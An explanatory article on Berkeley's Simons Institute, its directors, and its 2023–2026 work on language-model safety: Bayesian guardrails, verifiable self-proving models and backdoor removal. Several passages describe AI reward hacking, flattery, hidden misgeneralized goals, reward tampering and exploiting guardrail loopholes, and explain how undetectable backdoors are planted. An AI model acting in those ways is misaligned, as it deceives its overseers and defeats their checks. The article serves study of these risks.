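# The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing: its directors and its work on large language models and AI safety

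## The institute and its directors since 2012

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is a research institute at the University of California, Berkeley. It studies theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do, and how much time, memory or data they need to do it. Nearly all of its researchers are visitors who come for a few months to work together on one topic. Since 2023, some of these topics have concerned large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and how to make such systems safe.

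The institute opened on July 1, 2012, with $60 million from the Simons Foundation, a New York philanthropy that Jim Simons, a mathematician and investor, founded with Marilyn Simons. The names are easy to confuse, but the foundation supplied the money and the university runs the institute. Berkeley won the award in a competition, and the money was to cover ten years, according to SIAM News' *Berkeley Tops Competition for Simons Institute in Theoretical CS* (2012). The director is a Berkeley professor who reports to the university's vice chancellor for research, according to UC Berkeley's *Director and Full Professor*, a job advertisement from 2024. (The Simons Laufer Mathematical Sciences Institute, in the hills above the campus, is a separate body again.)

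Berkeley contributed places for several graduate students and Calvin Lab, a building in the middle of campus that used to hold chemistry laboratories. Companies have also paid for some of the work. Google was the first industrial partner, and Amazon gave a 2024 research award for a program on cryptography, according to Amazon Science's *Venkatesan Guruswami*.

### How a program comes about

The institute mainly runs research programs, which bring invited researchers together for several months to work on one topic and include workshops open to others. Two programs usually run at once each semester. The plan in 2012 was to have about sixty scientists on site at any time, sixteen of them postdocs. Only four people were to be permanent: the director, an associate director, and two senior scientists who would mentor the younger visitors as the topics changed each semester.

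Programs start as proposals from researchers elsewhere, who offer to organize them. In *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, associate director Sampath Kannan (2026) asked for proposals by June 15, 2026, for programs in fall 2027 or later. He encouraged proposers to contact the institute's leadership before the deadline for early feedback on their topic. He did not explain how proposals are reviewed, what part the institute's scientific advisory board plays, or who makes the final choice.

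After choosing a topic, the institute recruits participants. Winter (2025), in *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026*, invited applications from prospective research fellows, who take part in at least one semester-long program, and long-term visitors, who must be active researchers past their postdoctoral years. Applications were due by November 15, 2025, for programs beginning in fall 2026. Other researchers come only for the workshops, which usually last a few days.

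The April 2026 call let proposers ask for a short intensive program during a regular semester for the first time. They could already ask for a semester, a full year, a summer "cluster" or something more experimental. The new format may suit people who cannot leave their jobs for four months, which probably includes many researchers at AI companies. But it does not much shorten the wait for a program to begin, which is long for a field like AI. A short program proposed in June 2026 still could not start before fall 2027, fourteen months later.

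The institute sometimes returns to a topic over many years, as it has with cryptography. Kannan (2024) invited fellows to apply for *Cryptography 10 Years Later*, a summer 2025 sequel to a 2015 summer program. Participants returned for a reunion workshop in July 2026, and the science blogger lakshmic5 (2026) interviewed the organizers in *A Decade in Cryptography Research*.

Much of the talk was about obfuscation, which means scrambling a program's code so that it still runs but nobody can tell how it works. In 2015 this was speculative. The version that has since succeeded, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that no efficient attacker can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that are the same size and compute the same thing. Researchers now have a construction that they trust against ordinary computers. It is less clear whether obfuscation can withstand quantum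 computers, because attacks have broken the assumptions behind earlier proposals. "The jury's still out," Yuval Ishai, one of the organizers, told lakshmic5. By then, researchers were also asking what changes when AI agents offer the proofs and a human has to check them.

A director can influence the institute's work a fair amount, but mostly indirectly. In 2024, UC Berkeley advertised for a director who would identify important theoretical topics, oversee staff and operations, raise money, and attract leaders and participants for programs. A director can therefore encourage some proposals and discourage others, ask particular people to organize events, and help find funding. The organizers and speakers then decide the content of those events.

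Programs are also planned long in advance, so one can open under a director who had little to do with choosing it. The year-long program on language models began in fall 2024, just after Shafi Goldwasser stepped down as director, so much of the planning must have happened during her term. A workshop at the institute is therefore weak evidence of what the director at the time thinks about its subject.

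### Richard Karp, 2012 to 2017

Richard Karp, the founding director, was already one of the best-known people in the field. In 1972 he showed that 21 problems from quite different areas are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is central to the field. Karp had already received the Turing Award, the Kyoto Prize and the National Medal of Science when Yang (2012) announced the Berkeley institute in *$60 million Simons Foundation grant to launch theory of computing institute*.

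Karp's plans to take the theory of computing into other sciences reflected his own recent work on algorithms for genomics. "Nature seems to be computing in some sense," he told SIAM News. On this view, an immune system, a folding protein and evolution are all carrying out algorithms.

Physics interested him because it shares mathematics with computer science. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that explores a huge set of possibilities in many small random steps, can find the likely states of a model magnet. In economics, he pointed to a result by Berkeley's Christos Papadimitriou, with Constantinos Daskalakis and Paul Goldberg, showing that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and the result raises doubt about whether real markets can be relied upon to reach one.

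Berkeley listed four opening questions for the institute, none of them about AI: how life on Earth diversified in only four billion years, what regulates the immune response and the origin of cancer, how to keep databases private, and how to improve climate models. Karp also wanted visitors to work on problems in the theory of computing itself, such as P versus NP. The first programs, planned for fall 2013, were on big data and discrete analysis.

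Machine learning still became a program topic during Karp's term. By 2017, the Simons Foundation's *Shafi Goldwasser Appointed Director of the Simons Institute* listed it alongside quantum computing, genomics and computational economics. More than 1,000 visiting scientists had taken part in programs by then. Karp stepped down at the end of that year.

Alistair Sinclair was associate director from the institute's founding until summer 2017. Peter Bartlett succeeded him on July 1, 2017, and Kannan held the post by August 2024.

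### Shafi Goldwasser, 2018 to 2024

Shafi Goldwasser became director on January 1, 2018, after a worldwide search. She had taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1983 and had also been a professor at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel since 1993. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 1984.

Her fields are cryptography and computational complexity. With Silvio Micali, who shared the 2012 Turing Award with her, she introduced probabilistic encryption, which uses randomness so that the same message can produce many different ciphertexts. This matters in public-key encryption because anyone can encrypt a message. If "yes" always produced the same ciphertext, an eavesdropper could encrypt "yes" and compare the result with the ciphertext that was sent.

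Goldwasser also helped to invent the interactive proof, an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover convinces a weaker verifier that a statement is true. In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing more. lakshmic5 illustrates this with the children's book *Where's Waldo?*, in which the reader must find one small figure in a crowded picture. To show a friend that you know where Waldo is without giving away the spot, you can cover the book with a very large sheet of card that has a hole just big enough for Waldo. Your friend sees Waldo but cannot tell where the page lies under the card.

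For a long time such proofs were mostly theory. They are now used in practice, largely because blockchain companies wanted them and engineers worked hard to make them fast. Goldwasser's later research applies related ideas to checking AI models.

Goldwasser's goals for the institute were less specific than Karp's plan. In the Simons Foundation's announcement, she compared the place of algorithms in a computerized world to that of natural laws in the physical one. She was talking about algorithms that already run much of people's lives, whereas Karp had talked mainly about algorithms as a way to understand nature. She said the institute would keep looking for the fundamentals of computation and for findings that enable "technological progress and positive social change."

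She did not mention AI or its risks in her statement. Of the two appointments in 2017, Bartlett's was the more likely sign of an interest in machine learning. He had worked on neural networks for many years and is a leading figure in statistical learning theory, which studies when and why a system trained on one set of data will do well on new data.

### Who has led the institute since August 2024

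Goldwasser left the directorship in August 2024, after more than six and a half years. Some outdated biographies and reference pages still list her as director. Colwell's profile *The Silent Guardian*, in a University of California annual report for 2023–24, calls her the former director.

Berkeley was also looking for a successor that fall, with a deadline of November 11, 2024. The university offered a renewable initial term of five years and a tenured full professorship that the director would keep afterwards. By December 2026 Goldwasser was Leighton Professor of Mathematics at MIT, according to Fortune's *Shafi Goldwasser*. She has commented on AI as a former director since August 2024.

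Venkatesan Guruswami has since served as interim director. *Kaapi with Kuriosity*, a notice from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, gives him that title in announcing a public lecture he was due to give in the city on May 10, 2025. He probably took over when Goldwasser left, though the notice gives no starting date. He had moved to Berkeley from Carnegie Mellon University in January 2022 and was a senior scientist at the institute, according to the Guggenheim Foundation's *Venkatesan Guruswami*.

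Guruswami's main subject is error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors caused by noise. If any two valid messages differ in at least *d* places, the receiver can always repair any number of errors below *d*/2. Beyond that point, more than one valid message may fit what arrived. His doctoral thesis was on list decoding, which lets the receiver handle many more errors by accepting a short list of candidates instead of a single answer. He also co-organized the institute's spring 2024 program on codes.

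It is unclear who directs the institute as of December 2026, or how the 2024 search ended. No reliable source names a director after Guruswami or confirms that he still holds the post. The calls of October 2025 and April 2026 list Kannan as associate director but do not name a director.

### Language models, transformers and alignment

Readers need a few terms to follow the institute's work on AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training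 adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. In a step called attention, a transformer scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to each position in the text, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to blend information from the tokens. Standard attention compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for this step.

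Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Training a model to predict text is not enough, because a likely continuation may be false or harmful. Developers rely on further training and then on tests, but tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try.

Theoretical computer scientists would like something stronger, a safety guarantee. This is a mathematical proof, under stated assumptions, that a system will not fail in a given way or will do so only with a known small probability. Cryptographers already work this way, and they normally assume an adversary who looks for the worst possible input. Doing the same for language models is hard from the start, because one must define failure mathematically before ruling it out, and nobody has such a definition for much of what people want from a chatbot.

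## The language model programs and the AI safety workshops, 2023 to 2026

The institute began its work on large language models with a workshop from August 14 to 18, 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Umesh Vazirani, a Berkeley professor who works mostly on quantum computing, organized it. Goldwasser, who was still director, moderated one of the panels.

Much of the week was about what the models could do and why. Carpenter (2023) wrote in *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* that the most enjoyable talk was on copyright, by Pamela Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor. Copyright law treats artistic expression differently from function, so it treats novels differently from computer code, and companies train models on both. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI drew the only standing-room crowd. He said he couldn't discuss language models and talked about prediction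 and compression instead. The two are closely linked because a model that gives the next token a probability of *p* can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a better predictor can compress the same text into a smaller file.

A few talks were about safety. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether aligned models stay aligned when someone searches for inputs that make them misbehave. Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, spoke about watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that a detector can recognize it.

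Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the last few tokens to compute a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every possible next token. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* gets the score *r*^(1/*p*), and the system picks the token with the highest score. Each token is still chosen with probability *p*, so the text reads as it would without the scheme. But someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that they are unusually high for the tokens in the text. Thoroughly paraphrasing the text removes this pattern.

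### The special year and the partnership with Montreal

The institute then ran a program on language models for the full 2024–25 academic year. Surya Ganguli of Stanford gave the lecture *On large language models and transformers* (2024) at the opening boot camp on September 5. Other talks that fall covered alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright.

For the second half, from January to May 2025, the institute shared the organizing and the costs with IVADO, a Montreal consortium for AI research. IVADO (2024) announced a scientific committee of eight:

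- Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning
- Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist who also works at OpenAI
- Shafi Goldwasser and Umesh Vazirani of Berkeley
- Siva Reddy of McGill, Yejin Choi of Nvidia and Sasha Rush of Cornell, who work on language
- Surbhi Goel of the University of Pennsylvania, who works on the theory of machine learning

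Goldwasser had stepped down as director by then, but IVADO's *Large Language Models and Transformers* lists her as research director of the institute's "Resilience Research Pod."

The committee set broad questions, some of them in ordinary theory, such as whether an algorithm can train a transformer in time nearly proportional to the length of the input, instead of its square. Others were about scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. The committee asked whether these laws could explain why complex skills emerge in larger models. On safety, it asked how anyone can know that a model will do what its makers intend, and how to guard against destructive actions by the model or its users.

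The partners held three workshops that spring. The first, in February, compared how language models and people process language. The second, from March 31 to April 4, was about what should come after training ever larger transformers on fixed data. Only the third was mainly about safety.

### "Safety-Guaranteed LLMs," April 2025

Bengio, Reddy, Rush and Vazirani organized this workshop for April 14–18. They wanted to know how a superintelligent language model could remain safe and aligned with humans, and they called the event "futuristic" in flavor, according to IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs*.

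The title described a goal, and only some speakers addressed guarantees directly. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, could ever provide a guarantee. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center spoke on deriving probabilistic guarantees from a model's internals, and Goldwasser spoke on what cryptography can contribute. Other speakers focused on finding failures rather than ruling them out. Reddy covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety covered measuring hazards.

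Members of the public interrupted one talk to call for a stop to all AI development. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) reports the incident but does not identify the protesters or the speaker. IVADO took the interruption as a sign of rising public anxiety, though a few people at one talk are weak evidence of that.

The organizers suggested comparing "the Bayesian view of LLM safety versus the RL [reinforcement learning] view." They didn't define either view, but earlier papers by several speakers make the contrast clearer.

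### The Bayesian view

On the Bayesian view, a system should assign probabilities to several hypotheses about the world and decline an action if the probability of harm is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned this into a guardrail, a check that runs whenever an AI agent proposes an action. Two of the co-authors, Michael Cohen and Nikolay Malkin, also spoke at the workshop.

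The system updates the probability of each hypothesis using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the starting probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose an agent asks to delete an old folder on a company's server, and the guardrail's limit is a 5% chance of harm. There is a 75% chance that the folder is unused, in which case deleting it has a 1% chance of doing harm, and a 25% chance that some program still needs it, in which case the chance of harm is 60%. The server's log then shows that nothing opened the folder for a week, which had an 80% chance of happening if the folder is unused and a 10% chance if a program needs it. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 for an unused folder and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for a needed one, so the probability that a program needs the folder falls to 0.025/0.625, or 4%.

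The guardrail could now average the harm over both hypotheses. This gives 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 60%, or about 3.4%, which is under the limit. Bengio and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, in which the guardrail picks the hypothesis with the largest probability times harm and uses the harm predicted by that hypothesis. Here that hypothesis is still "a program needs it," so the guardrail uses 60% and declines.

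| Evidence | Chance a program needs the folder | Average harm | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 15.8% | Decline | Decline |
| One quiet week | 4% | 3.4% | Allow | Decline |
| Two quiet weeks | 0.5% | 1.3% | Allow | Allow |

Bengio and colleagues proved that, after enough observations, the cautious rule never underestimates the true probability of harm, provided the observations are independent and come from the same source. They did not prove how many observations are enough. An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

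They therefore proved a second bound that does not need independence. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among those it kept. If α is less than δ times the starting probability of the true hypothesis, the guardrail never drops the true hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ. With α at 2%, the guardrail keeps "a program needs it" after the first quiet week and drops it after the second. If a program does need the folder, the chance of ever dropping that hypothesis is at most about 8%, since 0.02/0.25 = 0.08.

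Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions but also rejected almost every action. With a moderate α, it did about as well as plain averaging, so the extra theory added little here. The limit on risk per turn also matters, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

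The approach works only if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, which is a strong requirement when the hypotheses are about the whole world. Someone must also supply data about harm, and as long as the records are accurate, those data fit "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" equally well. An agent might learn to exploit the difference. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for anything realistic, so a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might find loopholes in those estimates.

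*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that no guardrail of any kind can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one unless some algorithm can decide what the policy forbids. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever delete a file, so no guardrail can perfectly enforce a ban on writing such programs. "Safety-guaranteed" therefore can't in general mean "never wrong," though this doesn't refute the Bayesian view, which accepts some errors from the start.

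### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio presented a more ambitious version of the idea at the workshop, in a public lecture on April 15 that was part of a series named after Richard Karp. His proposed "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It could help researchers or act as a guardrail on agents that other people build. Bengio was asking for a different kind of AI, whereas the protesters wanted development to stop.

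*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed design for a system called the Predictor. The Predictor would learn from text that labels most statements as claims. For example, it would get "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe" instead of "this drug is safe," and it would have to estimate separately how likely the drug is to be safe. Training would never reward the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Bengio and colleagues think it would then have no incentive to start influencing events.

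They also proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, among Predictors drawn at random before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

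Those numbers are only an illustration, and the guarantee depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a catastrophe would take many coordinated false assurances of safety, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They support these claims with plausible arguments rather than measurements. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, adversarial prompts or harm from honest mistakes.

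### The reinforcement learning view

On the reinforcement learning view, developers make the model itself safe by rewarding safe behavior. Chris Manning of Stanford had described the usual method at the 2023 workshop. People compare answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. As Carpenter noted, this is a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

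1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

An answer that is two points ahead should win about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Barak's talk, "AI Safety via Inference-Time Compute," was about the computation a model does while answering. Barak and colleagues at OpenAI had recently introduced deliberative alignment, which gives a model time to reason about safety before it replies. Developers show a reasoning model written safety rules, collect its reasoning about them, and use that reasoning for further training, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Reinforcement learning follows, in which a second model with access to the rules scores the answers.

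A big practical advantage of this approach is that it works on existing models. Nobody has to list hypotheses about the world or define harm mathematically. But the rewards have to reflect what people want, and the training examples have to be varied enough for good behavior to carry over to new situations.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three ways that training a model with rewards can go wrong. The reward may be a poor measure of the goal, so that the model follows its instructions literally without doing what was intended. If human raters like flattery, for example, the model learns to flatter. A model may also learn a different goal that happens to produce good behavior in training and testing, and then act on it after release. Or it may tamper with the reward mechanism itself, as one model had already tried and failed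 to do.

These problems are real, even though Bengio is arguing for a rival approach. More training of the same kind won't necessarily reveal them, because a model that has learned the wrong goal can still pass every test. Reinforcement learning has a much better practical record so far, while the Bayesian approach offers theorems whose assumptions nobody has verified for a large language model. Developers could also combine the two by using a Bayesian guardrail to check an agent trained through rewards.

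### "The Hot Mess of AI" and other events in 2026

Both views are partly about AI systems that consistently pursue the wrong goal. In 2026 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein of Anthropic gave a talk at the institute, "The Hot Mess of AI," on whether AI failures take this form. The talk was based on *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote.

They put the same question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

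error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always fails in the same way, to 1, when its errors are all inconsistent.

For coding tasks, they counted a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0. Suppose two models each fail 30% of the time. The first always fails the same three tests out of ten, so running it again never fixes a failure. It has no variance and an incoherence of 0. The second passes each test on 70% of its attempts, so running it again may well fix a failure. Its bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives an incoherence of 0.21/0.30, or 0.7.

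Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Models often reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent.

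Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Nearly all the tasks had known right answers, and they believe the models' training had not aimed at the wrong thing for those tasks. Where training does aim at the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, which is close to Bengio's worry about rewards. An agent can also pursue one goal by many different means, so varied behavior doesn't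 rule out a fixed aim. The models tested also date from 2025 and are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

Still, the finding matters for the Bayesian guarantee, because Bengio and colleagues leave honest, uncoordinated mistakes out of it. If most failures on long tasks are mistakes of that kind, a proof against coordinated deception would cover only a small part of the failures.

On April 30, 2026, the institute held an afternoon workshop on AI governance with the Tech Policy Initiative of CITRIS, a University of California technology institute. According to Funcheap's *AI Governance Workshop*, the organizers asked how research can reach policymakers more effectively and which regulatory frameworks can keep up with rapid technical change. The keynote speakers were Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on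 technology policy in the Biden White House.

Theorists at the institute have also been discussing how AI will affect their own work. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, the blogger siddevic praised a discussion Hsin-Yuan Huang led there on the future of research in theoretical computer science, and thought that nearly everyone in the field now considers the question urgent.

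## Goldwasser's research on verifying AI models

Goldwasser spoke at the April 2025 workshop about what cryptography can contribute to AI safety, a question she had been working on for several years. Cryptographers usually assume that the other party may be lying, and then ask what they can still be sure of. Goldwasser treats an AI model, or the company that trained it, the same way. She looks for checks that hold however bad the model is, rather than trying to find out whether it is honest or how it works inside.

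Verification is a practical need because most people use models that someone else trained and runs. Goldwasser told UCNI, a University of California research initiative, that people need to "ensure that programs running remotely are doing what they claim."

Goldwasser first studied how to verify a model's training. In 2021, while she was director, she and three colleagues asked whether someone could check a model trained by an untrusted party with far fewer resources than it takes to train one. They began developing proof systems for this, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). These checks assess how good the model is on average, so they don't establish whether any particular answer is right.

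### Interactive proofs

Goldwasser's main tool is the interactive proof, which she introduced with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in 1985. Suppose a friend claims to taste the difference between two brands of cola. You toss a coin out of sight, pour one brand or the other depending on the result, and ask your friend which it is. Someone guessing will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers you can be confident that your friend was telling the truth, even though you can't taste the difference yourself.

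Your friend is the prover here and you are the verifier. In the standard definition, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) sets out, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has to work quickly and can use random numbers. The proof system must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability called the soundness error.

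Interactive proofs are attractive for AI because soundness holds even against a prover that is far more capable than the verifier, knows exactly how the verifier works and does its best to deceive it. Building on work by others, Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding the answer takes an extremely long time. The verifier is always fast, but the honest prover may be slow.

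### Self-proving models

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applied interactive proofs to individual answers from a model. The paper came out in May 2024, three months before Goldwasser stepped down as director, and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

They start from the fact that a test score is only an average. If a model scores 90% on algebra tests and answers "42" to your question, you can't tell from the score whether that answer is correct. Asking the model to explain itself isn't a reliable check, because models can also write convincing arguments for wrong answers.

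A self-proving model gives an answer and then must prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fairly simple program that people write for one task and mathematically prove to be sound. It doesn't learn, and it is the same for every model. A model's verifiability is the probability that, for a question from a given source, it gives an answer and a proof that the verifier accepts.

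If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is *s*, the model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*. For example, if the verifier accepts 96% of the time and has at most a 1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, at least 95% of the answers are right.

Verifiability is still an average over questions, but soundness holds for every question. A model with 99% accuracy and no verifier gives one wrong answer in a hundred, and you don't know which. With a self-proving model, the verifier rejects nearly every wrong answer, so you can rely on the answers it accepts. When it rejects one, you can ask again or try a better model. It may also reject a right answer if the proof is bad, which leaves you with fewer usable answers.

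Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 212 and 159, the model answers 53 and adds a proof:

1·212 − 1·159 = 53

The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers (212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53) and that the equation holds. The equation rules out a larger common divisor, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53, and so can't be larger than 53.

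If the model had answered 51, the first check would have failed. An answer of 1 would pass that check, since 1 divides everything, but the model would then have to find multiples of 212 and 159 that add up to 1. None exist, because every such sum is a multiple of 53. No false answer has a valid proof, so the soundness error is zero. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions.

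### Training a model to prove its answers

A model that is good at finding answers can't necessarily prove them, so Amit and colleagues developed two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate proofs that the verifier has accepted. These proofs have to be supplied, for instance by an ordinary algorithm that finds them. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own answers and proofs, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. RLVF doesn't need a supply of proofs, but it works only if the verifier accepts some of the model's early attempts, so Amit and colleagues used transcript learning first.

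They proved that transcript learning works if it has enough examples, and that the number needed grows at most with the square of the proof's length. But the theorem assumes that training is like climbing a single smooth hill, with no lower peaks to get stuck on, which isn't true of neural networks in general. They have no such theorem for RLVF.

The researchers trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

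| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning and RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcript learning, the model gave a right answer that it couldn't prove 38.5% of the time. RLVF reduced this a lot but took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for either kind of transcript learning. Including intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder, worked best by far. For example, dividing 212 by 159 leaves 53, and dividing 159 by 53 leaves no remainder, so the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53.

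Every model proved more answers than it could have by only copying out these steps. A model that only copied should fail whenever Euclid's algorithm needs more steps than the training examples showed. Amit and colleagues calculated how often that happens to find the most answers such a model could prove.

This is a toy problem, which Euclid's algorithm already solves perfectly and almost instantly without a neural network. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers with only a small loss of accuracy, but it gives little evidence of how well this would work on harder tasks.

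Amit and colleagues also argue that RLVF is already in wide use, because they count "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards," a common way to train reasoning models, as a version of it. Co-author Orr Paradise was more cautious in his MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models* (2026), where he listed "RLVF adoption (sort of)." His caution seems right to me, because developers often reward a model for matching a stored answer, which works in training but can't confirm the answer to a new question.

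A sound verifier helps with one of Bengio's worries about rewards, since a model can't score well by giving wrong answers that look right. But the guarantee assumes that the model can't rewrite the verifier's code or change the recorded result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may also worry that someone has tampered with a model. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to flag suspicious tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, but the seller has built it to approve any return with a small secret alteration, such as "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street." The seller can then sell tax evaders the right alteration. Testing the model on ordinary returns won't reveal the backdoor.

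Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can give some models backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser was director at the time. In his talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Scott Aaronson said that other researchers had since found technical issues in the paper and that the matter needs more work. One of those researchers, Neekon Vafa, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, whose defense doesn't depend on the 2022 result.

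The 2024 paper came out in November, after Goldwasser had left the directorship, and the conference version followed in June 2025. The paper's central idea is that you can remove a backdoor without finding it.

The method comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers but keeps only the last two digits, and it is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 38 + 45, you pick a random number, say 71, and ask the program for 38 + 71 and 45 − 71 instead. The correct replies are 9 and 74 (since 45 − 71 is −26, and adding 100 gives 74). You then ask for 9 + 74. The correct reply is 83, which equals 38 + 45 because the 71 cancels out.

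All three replies are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. If you repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result, the chance of an error quickly becomes tiny. Rigging the program's reply to 38 + 45 wouldn't help an attacker, because you would hardly ever ask it for that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted this to models whose correct answers follow certain kinds of rules. The simplest is a linear rule. Suppose house prices rise in a straight line with floor area, and you don't trust a model's price for a house of 100 square meters. You could ask about houses of 60 and 80 square meters instead. If the model gives $200,000 and $260,000, the line through those points gives $320,000 for your house.

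With many features, you choose two random houses on a line with yours, so that each looks like an ordinary house when taken alone. The model is right about most ordinary houses, so both prices are probably good. You repeat this several times and take the median, so that a few bad prices don't matter. An older defense, randomized smoothing, tests the model on inputs very close to yours, but an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for all of those too.

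But extending a line magnifies errors. To get within δ of the right answer with *n* features, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs. If houses have 100 features and you can tolerate an error of $20,000, the model must be within $10 for most houses. A refined version loses less accuracy if the noise in the true prices is random and not malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a method for polynomial rules, which can multiply features together, but the errors grow much faster.

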